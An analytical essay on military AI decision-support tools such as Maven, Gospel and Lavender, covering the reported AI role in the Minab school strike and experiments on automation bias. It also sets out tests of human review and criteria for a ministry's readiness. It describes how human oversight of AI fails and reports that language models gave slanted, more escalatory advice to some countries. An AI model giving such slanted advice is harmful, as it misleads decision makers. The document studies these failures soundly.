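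Henley does not say who judged the plans in DASH 3, how many they judged, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. She also does not give results for the other six tools or say how serious the failures were. A plan that wastes fuel would count the same as a plan that bombs a hospital. In MASH, the battle managers evaluated software that programmers were changing in response to their comments, so by the second week the managers were partly judging their own ideas. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and offered only early trends in speed.

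The Air Force also plans to change people's role in decisions. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund distinguishes people who help to build a decision from people who make the final choice after a computer has ranked and sequenced the options. A person decides in both arrangements, but someone who hasn't helped to build the plan has fewer chances to notice that it doesn't account for the weather, so the Air Force should test the two arrangements separately.

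### Maven in the war against Iran

The Pentagon used AI to help plan a large war before these experiments had ended. Its main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which highlights possible targets on a digital map. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces the system to a 2017 project that helped analysts search drone footage. Maven now also assesses the available forces and offers commanders options for a strike. Users can question it in ordinary language through Claude, a model the Pentagon decided to replace after a dispute with its developer, Anthropic.

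The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, greatly increased Maven's use. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). As the older systems disappear, it will become harder to measure how well staffs would have done without Maven.

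In March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" with helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, in line with the Center for Strategic and International Studies' estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down. Stanley's statement doesn't show how many of those targets Maven found, how many it ranked, and how many it only displayed.

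News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, with exact coordinates, and ranked them by importance. The same article says the military relied on the system to strike 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts do not establish that AI chose all 1,000, because the sources described proposals and nobody has said how many of those became strikes.

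### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

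In September a UN fact-finding mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

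The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March but had not released the findings by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to delay the release until after the elections. Public information about AI's part comes mainly from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg. Many newspapers have repeated their account, but they all rely on Bloomberg's report.

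According to these officials, the school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show walls between the school and the base by 2017, and play markings on the ground in 2018. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Central Command's staff fed the old listing into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

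Some of the staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible, but nobody had built it in before the war.

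The officials also blamed decisions unrelated to software. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, which left Central Command with one such specialist instead of ten. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site.

If this account is right, the false listing was a human error, Maven passed it on quickly, and people trusted the software to make a check it didn't make. We still don't know whether Maven ranked the school higher than a human planner would have, or whether a slower staff using the same database would have caught the error. Details about the imagery are also unsettled. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, but imagery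 of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial images already showed the walls and markings.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Journalists had reported on similar software in Israel's war in Gaza. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged the system and says an analyst compares its recommendations with his own identification of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but the new technology produced 100 in a day.

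Lavender is more disputed. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. They said officers then spent as little as 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

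The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts describe software that helps analysts gather information about suspected militants, but they conflict over whether, in practice, a name on the list was enough for an attack. Outsiders have no records that would settle this.

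The press often misstates the accuracy figure too. Abraham's sources described a precision of 90%, meaning that 90% of the people Lavender marked were militants. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, for example, instead says that Lavender had a "10% false positive rate", which would normally mean that it marked 10% of the people who were not militants. Gaza had more than half a million adult men, most of them civilians, so such a rate would have put around 50,000 civilians on the list, more people than it reportedly held.

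Even perfect identification would not have prevented all the harm. Abraham's sources said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military says it assesses the expected civilian harm for every target individually. If the sources are right, many civilians died because of a limit that people had set, which better software would not have changed.

### What would count as evidence

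To check whether such a system is reliable, a defence ministry could start by measuring the number of wrong identifications per strike. Investigators would need to examine a random sample of strikes afterwards, because newspapers mostly report the deadliest errors. For the Iran war, officials have given the number of targets but not the number of errors. If one target in 200 was misidentified, that would be 65 of the 13,000.

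The ministry can also compare civilian harm with an earlier campaign. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in its operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). About as many people died in the school in Minab alone. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the 2026 war was far larger. A fair comparison would need similar targets, weapons, population density and limits on civilian harm, and honest counts for both campaigns. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. Planning without today's AI tools evidently didn't guarantee accuracy. If the ministry compared a careful count of an AI system's errors with the old official figures, the system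 would look dangerous.

The share of plans that reviewers reject is easier to collect but hard to interpret. If they reject 2%, the plans may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving them without reading them. To tell which, the ministry needs to know how often reviewers catch errors, and it must run separate experiments to measure that. It should also record why reviewers rejected each plan and have another team examine some of the plans they approved.

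Little of this evidence is public. The Air Force has released a few percentages from simulations. When asked in the spring about Maven's performance against Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a list of the system's weaknesses, but publishing an overall error rate would reveal much less. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A military that doesn't check can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

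### Speed and the number of errors

Advocates of these systems argue that faster and better-informed planning spares lives. A planner with more data is less likely to mistake a school for a barracks, and one who finishes the routine work in minutes can spend the time saved looking for civilians. Software may also suggest safer options. A sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might have done the job without endangering the crew. Lewis thinks tools could help prevent civilian harm but says militaries rarely ask for features that do this.

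Critics reply that faster planning leads to more decisions and therefore more errors. Suppose a staff without AI plans 50 strikes a day and gets 2% wrong, which is one error a day. If AI lets the staff plan 340 strikes a day and halves the error rate to 1%, it will make more than three errors a day.

Either argument can be right, depending on what the military does with the time it saves. If it attacks the same 5,000 targets, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% prevents 50 wrong strikes. If it uses the time to attack more targets, the number of wrong strikes may rise. The evidence from recent wars mostly supports the critics. Kochavi presented the increase in targets as an achievement, and before the Minab strike the hours saved did not go into a review by specialists in civilian harm.

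The Iran war so far gives little support to the argument that a faster campaign saves lives overall by ending the war sooner. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the fighting was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. One war can't settle the question, since this one might have gone no better with slower planning.

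The case for speed is stronger for plans that don't involve attacking anyone. In the border case, a tool like those in DASH 3 could propose new bases and routes for the aircraft in under a minute, leaving staff most of the six hours to check fuel, runways and weather.

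## Test people and AI working together

Even if an AI system can give staff a new plan for their aircraft in under a minute, they still have to check it. Governments rely on such checks to catch the system's mistakes, but a reviewer can also overturn correct output. A good system and a competent person may therefore do worse together than the system would alone.

### What a reviewer adds and takes away

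Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building is a barracks, and is wrong 5% of the time. One reviewer catches half of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 25 of the 50 errors remain and the reviewer adds about 10 new ones, so about 3.5% are wrong. A less attentive reviewer catches a tenth of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct answers. That leaves 45 of the original errors and adds about 29 new ones, so about 7.4% are wrong, compared with 5% without review.

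With a system error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a rate *o* of overturning correct answers, the share left wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *o* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*). For someone who catches half the errors of the 5% system, the limit is about 2.6%. If the supplier cuts the system's error rate to 1%, the limit falls to about 0.5%. The attentive reviewer, who overturns 1% of correct answers, reduced errors in the original system but would raise the improved system's error rate from 1% to about 1.5%.

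This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 1,000 answers are proposed targets, the inattentive reviewer stops five wrong strikes and blocks 28 or 29 correct ones. The review is worth doing if a wrong strike is at least six times as bad as a missed one. Many people would accept that ratio for air strikes, but perhaps not for a battery that defends a city against missiles.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

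### How people misjudge a machine

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors among students in a simple flight simulation, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students who monitored the gauges without an automated aid responded to 97% of a set of events. Those with an aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, most students followed the advice, although they knew that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

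The bias may come from a sensible way of saving effort, since people check a machine less after it has been right for weeks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Rare errors are also harder to see. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

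Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, where people reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than they are. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Fear of blame may add to this aversion. People generally judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, so an officer who rejects a correct recommendation to strike risks less blame than one who approves a wrong one.

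Aversion to AI can also lead to deaths. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* describes an argument that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, made in 2021. He cited an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. If software identified targets better than people do, officers who ignored it would kill some civilians unnecessarily.

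### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each person went through the same procedure:

1. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail, and practised on five images.
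2. They classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the image hidden.
3. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Its correctness was random.
4. They kept or changed their answer.

The main results come from the five easier images, where people could check the advice for themselves.

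| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, when the AI's advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. Skill may explain some of this gap, since the public's practice score was close to chance and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

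The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is hard to interpret. They say they looked for cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. However, they analysed 516 rounds for cadets, close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The 44.4% may therefore include many cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was right and matched the AI's advice. They also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

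Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Knowledge of AI and experience with it also did not significantly predict who made these errors. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

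Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would be sensible to trust a tested source more. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also shows how easily a supplier's assurance could lead people to trust a product more than they should.

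### Soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to real targeting. The abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system and studied how it affected decisions about strikes.

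One of them, Shereshevsky (2026), summarised the results for the Carnegie Endowment in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially clear where many civilians were likely to be harmed, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

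This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, but it doesn't show that they reviewed the proposals well. Someone who approved 80% of the software's proposals and 90% of the officers' would seem averse to the machine, yet might still have approved most of its errors. To find out, researchers would need to include proposals they know are wrong and count how many are approved. Closing the gap in approval rates is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the officers.

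### Why the findings differ

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a third result, from simulation experiments in which AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, for better or worse. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could perceive directly.

The experiments' results partly conflict because they measured different things. The West Point study recorded whether people changed an answer they had already given, and the Israeli study recorded whether they approved strikes. Committing to an answer first probably makes people rely less on the machine. How much they can see for themselves may matter too. A person can see an aircraft's tail on the screen, but an officer approving a strike on a distant building knows little about it beyond what the system and the intelligence staff provide.

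These experiments also provide little evidence about long-term use or missing alerts. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its task could not measure errors of omission. Such an error appears in the reported account of the Minab strike, in which staff assumed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence and took the absence of an alert as reassurance. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop intuition through practice and that relying on AI gradually erodes this intuition. The argument is theoretical, but short experiments could not detect such a decline if it exists.

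Reports from wars are also inconclusive. The reported 20-second checks of names from Lavender sound like extreme automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions within seconds are probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced system that combined radar data and guided missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US Navy reconstructed the events:

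1. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The flight was 27 minutes late, and a sailor who checked the timetable did not find it.
2. An operator reported a radio code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment set to read signals from the airport, where it picked up another aircraft.
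3. The crew sent warnings by radio, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. It did not answer.
4. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The ship's own recordings show that it was climbing steadily and sending a civilian code.
5. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles. All 290 people on board died.

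Fogarty attributed the misreading to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expected an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The equipment made the misreading easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat.

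Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the correct altitude and code but gave the crew no verdict to reject. An accurate sensor is not enough if its users misread the display, so the ministry should test its system with the screens, noise and interruptions of a real crisis.

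### The Patriot batteries

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries defended coalition forces against missiles. On 23 March one of them shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry described what happened:

1. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that its headquarters had.
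2. The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad, because they covered many types of such missiles from around the world.
3. The system sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the software, and they fired.

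The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. This crew accepted a wrong classification, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. Both crews thought they were under attack and had minutes or less to decide.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When the screens showed what seemed to be a ballistic missile, headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers. Nobody ordered it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had not understood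 that taking the launchers off standby would remove the human safeguard against firing.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The batteries had engaged nine enemy missiles, almost certainly with success each time, but had also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even a system that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets. Operators had learned to trust the largely automatic system, and the board called for them to have more control.

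### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

A crisis team also has to respond to a rival that uses AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports two crisis games played in early 2023 by 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange had a dispute at sea with Purple, another nuclear power. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same information, except that only one group knew how capable Purple's AI was. Without telling the players, the organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance. These escalated over three rounds from a standoff to widespread conventional strikes.

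Most comparisons found no significant difference between players who knew Purple's AI capability and players who did not. Both groups combined diplomatic, economic and military measures in the first round, and exerted similar overall pressure. They also chose similar parts of Purple's military network to attack, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The exception was the third round, when players who did not know Purple's AI capability chose a stronger conventional response.

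CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but 29 players are too few to establish that. With about 15 people in each group, a game could easily miss an important difference. The one significant result may also be a fluke. If six independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will occur about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The games tested how people behave towards a rival's AI. No player used an AI adviser, so the results don't show how well people work with one.

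The discussions are still useful to the border team. Players in both groups wanted more surveillance but worried that Purple's AI might misread it. The team and its neighbour could make the same kind of mistake about each other's software. The two governments might reduce this risk by telling each other in advance which decisions software cannot trigger.

### What a human decision requires

A promise that a human will always decide means little unless that person has enough time, the authority to refuse, and information that does not come from the system under review.

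Time is the easiest of these to check. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the Iran campaign's 340 or so targets a day would have taken about 113 hours of work a day, or about 14 people doing nothing else for an eight-hour shift. Automation often leaves fewer people to do this work. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven and 20 personnel to match the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work, but some might have noticed a mistake.

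Independent information is harder to get. The system's explanation can help a reviewer find a weak argument, but it is not a second source. The Israeli result that explanations increase trust is a reason for concern as well as hope. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the border case, the team should be able to see the original images and the neighbour's notice of the exercise, and to phone an analyst who has not seen the AI's assessment.

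An officer may have the formal right to refuse but expect to be penalised for using it. Petrov, for instance, had to tell his superiors that their satellite system was wrong. A ministry can test this in a drill by giving an officer a recommendation that is wrong but looks urgent, and watching what the officer's superior does when the officer rejects it. If the superior demands a written justification for each refusal but none for an approval, officers will soon learn that approving is easier.

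### Choices made before the final approval

A person can have all of this and still choose from options that a machine has narrowed. Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command &amp; Control* (2026) that approval of a strike comes far too late if algorithms have already positioned forces and set priorities. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) compares a decision to a dinner whose recipe the software has changed before anyone sits down. In the border case, the system might start with twelve responses and show the minister the three it ranks highest. If it has dropped the telephone call, the minister can decide freely among the three without ever considering a call.

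Advice can also be slanted even when it leaves nothing out. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds tested eight language models in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, and all eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. A British minister who saw only the advice for Britain would have no way to notice the difference.

Requiring approval at every step would give up much of the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intentions into the software, so that human choices limit every automated step. That would help with preferences people can state in advance, such as making a phone call before taking any step the neighbour can see. It would help less in situations nobody foresaw, and people would still have to test whether the software follows its instructions.

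Approving each action separately also gives nobody control over the combined effect. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, partly because they could not find them all. Software that finds fifty a day removes that limit. Every approval might then be lawful and careful, yet the campaign could cause far more destruction than anyone would have chosen at the start. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and we don't know whether armies in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without the software. A commander could guard against such destruction by setting a limit on the whole campaign as well as reviewing each strike.

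### A trial for the border team

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for evaluating the whole arrangement of model, data, interface, operators, command structure and tempo. For the ministry, this means a trial in which teams of its own duty officers assess past exercises that have known outcomes and that the system has not seen. Each team would assess some cases with the system and others without it. Half the teams, chosen at random, would start with the system and the rest without it, so that practice does not favour either way of working. The system would also assess every case alone.

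The organisers should plant errors in some of the AI's assessments. These should be as rare as the system's real errors, because officers who expect a mistake every few minutes will be unusually alert. The test will take a long time, since a catch rate based on few errors is very uncertain. If officers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, planting 40 errors at that rate takes about 800 assessments, which could be spread over several months of ordinary shifts. That would also show whether officers become less careful as they get used to the system.

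The ministry can use the same trial to compare officers who write down their own assessment before seeing the AI's with officers who see the AI's first. Writing first takes longer but records what people thought without the AI. To check whether the system narrows the options officers consider, some teams would receive its three best responses and others all twelve. If teams with the full list often telephone the neighbour and teams with the short list hardly ever do, the software's selection is partly determining the decision.

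## Check whether the institutions are ready

Even if the border team's trial shows that officers do better with the system than without it, the ministry may not be ready to use it. For example, half the night shift may never have trained on it, or nobody may have the authority to switch it off. A government's promise to wait until it is "fully prepared" commits it to nothing, because a minister who wants the system can declare the ministry prepared tomorrow and an opponent can always ask for one more study.

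Six conditions are specific enough for an inspector to check: independent testing, legal authority, qualified users, incident reporting, a named person who is accountable for the system, and a working fallback. CSET's advice to commanders covers much of this list. It recommends trained operators, certified units, records of failures and a Responsible AI Officer in each unit. A ministry should also require a fallback and check that both the law and the supplier's contract allow the use.

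### Testing and legal authority

Testing is independent if the testers gain nothing from a good result. They should test the version the ministry will actually use, on the ministry's own cases, against pass marks set beforehand. The evidence that this happened is a report that gives the version number, the errors and the testers' employer. In practice the supplier or the office that runs the programme often does the testing, as the Air Force did in its DASH experiments. Even a good test becomes much less useful if the supplier updates the model a month later.

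US government lawyers argued at a July 2026 court hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Testers can still count a model's errors, but by the rule of three, 300 tests without a dangerous error wouldn't rule out an error rate as high as 1%.

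President Trump had ordered standard test methods a few weeks earlier, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them for review. They will publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see how demanding the tests are.

To check legal authority, the inspector should look for a signed document that names the role, the degree of delegation and the setting. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which a system may be used, and to prepare to change its settings as conditions change. The ministry's document might allow the system to assess exercises in peacetime and withdraw that permission once fighting starts, because nobody has tested the system on wartime data. The usual failure is gradual, and within a year officers may also be planning with a tool authorised only for awareness.

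### Users and incident reports

An institution can show that its users are qualified with exam results and a rota that puts a qualified officer on every shift. The exam should include wrong AI outputs that the officer has to catch. CSET wants people involved in lethal operations to pass an official examination suited to their role.

Organisations tend to count people who have attended a course or who simply have an account. Maven gained roughly 200 users a day between January and September 2026, but that figure does not show how many could recognise an outdated target listing. Trump's memorandum also ordered a training curriculum for national security staff by 3 October, seven months after the Pentagon began using Maven in the war against Iran.

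An incident register is harder to judge, because a short one may mean that the system works well or that nobody reports its mistakes. The ministry can use the error rate from its trial to tell which. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases during the trial and has since made 800 assessments, it has probably made about 40 errors. A register with four entries would then suggest that officers missed or failed to report nine out of ten errors.

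Officers have reasons not to report errors. A report may expose their own mistake, and a near miss leaves no damage to explain. American aviation addresses this by letting pilots report their errors to NASA, usually without a penalty from the regulator. CSET wants Responsible AI Officers to record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, as the armed services already do for accidents. Suppliers also see errors, and a US Senate bill would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

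### An answerable person and a fallback

A named person must be accountable for the system and able to suspend it without asking permission. A different officer should keep the incident register, because the person accountable for the system has a reason to leave incidents out.

*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) explains why a formal appointment may not be enough. When software filters the data, ranks the threats and passes the result through several approvals, the commander remains responsible, but perhaps nobody has controlled the whole decision. The argument is theoretical and not backed by data, but it fits the reported account of the Minab strike, in which an outdated listing passed through several people and Maven without anyone catching it. Trump's memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable "at every level of command", but an inspector would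 still have to ask which of them can stop a particular system immediately.

A fallback is ready if the team can do the work with the AI system switched off. An unannounced drill is the best evidence that they can, and a written contingency plan is only weak evidence. Fallbacks usually get worse after the system proves useful, because the ministry retires the older software and the analysts who did the work by hand move on.

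The Pentagon recently had to test its fallback when it decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude in Maven and elsewhere. It announced the break around the start of the war with Iran. By June it had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk, and it had until the end of September to finish. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the switch was causing minimal disruption. Seven months is perhaps quick for such a large organisation, but a crisis team that lost its model would need a working replacement within minutes.

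### An assessment of the border ministry

Suppose the ministry wants to give its crisis team automated assessments of exercises on the eastern border, for information only, and an inspector visits after the trial. The inspector's findings are invented, but none would be unusual.

| Condition | What the inspector finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | A university team tested the system on 60 past exercises; the supplier has since replaced the image model | Not met |
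| Legal authority | The minister approved displaying assessments; the product can also draft call-up orders, and that function is still on | Not met |
| Qualified users | 14 of 20 duty officers passed the exam; two nights a week have no qualified officer | Partly met |
| Incident reporting | Four entries, when the trial's error rate implies about 40 | Not met |
| Named person | The head of the crisis centre, who can suspend the system alone | Met |
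| Fallback | In a drill without the system, the team reached an assessment in five hours | Barely met |

The ministry is not ready, but the list shows how it could get ready. It can switch off the drafting function and change the rota within days. The university team can rerun the 60 exercises on the new image model in perhaps a week. The incident register will take months, since officers have to learn that reports lead to repairs, not punishment. Without the system, the manual method would take five of the six hours and leave only one to act, so the ministry should also practise that method until it is faster.

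A system that recommended calling up reserves would need stricter pass marks. Officers would have to show that they reject bad recommendations under a deadline, and a fallback that took five hours would probably be too slow.

### Which rules apply today

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, and the design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD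 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also requires clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for trained operators to turn functions on and off.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviews work. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials told DefenseScoop (2023) that the process had started but declined to discuss particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that officials can waive reviews and that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

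Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending in late July. As far as public reporting shows, the 2023 text was still the latest version in late November.

The directive mostly leaves out decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It proposes to define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without a person stepping in, including software that directs other weapons. This would close a gap, but a tool that recommends targets to a person, as Maven does, could still fall outside that definition. A list of recommended targets reportedly included the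 school in Minab.

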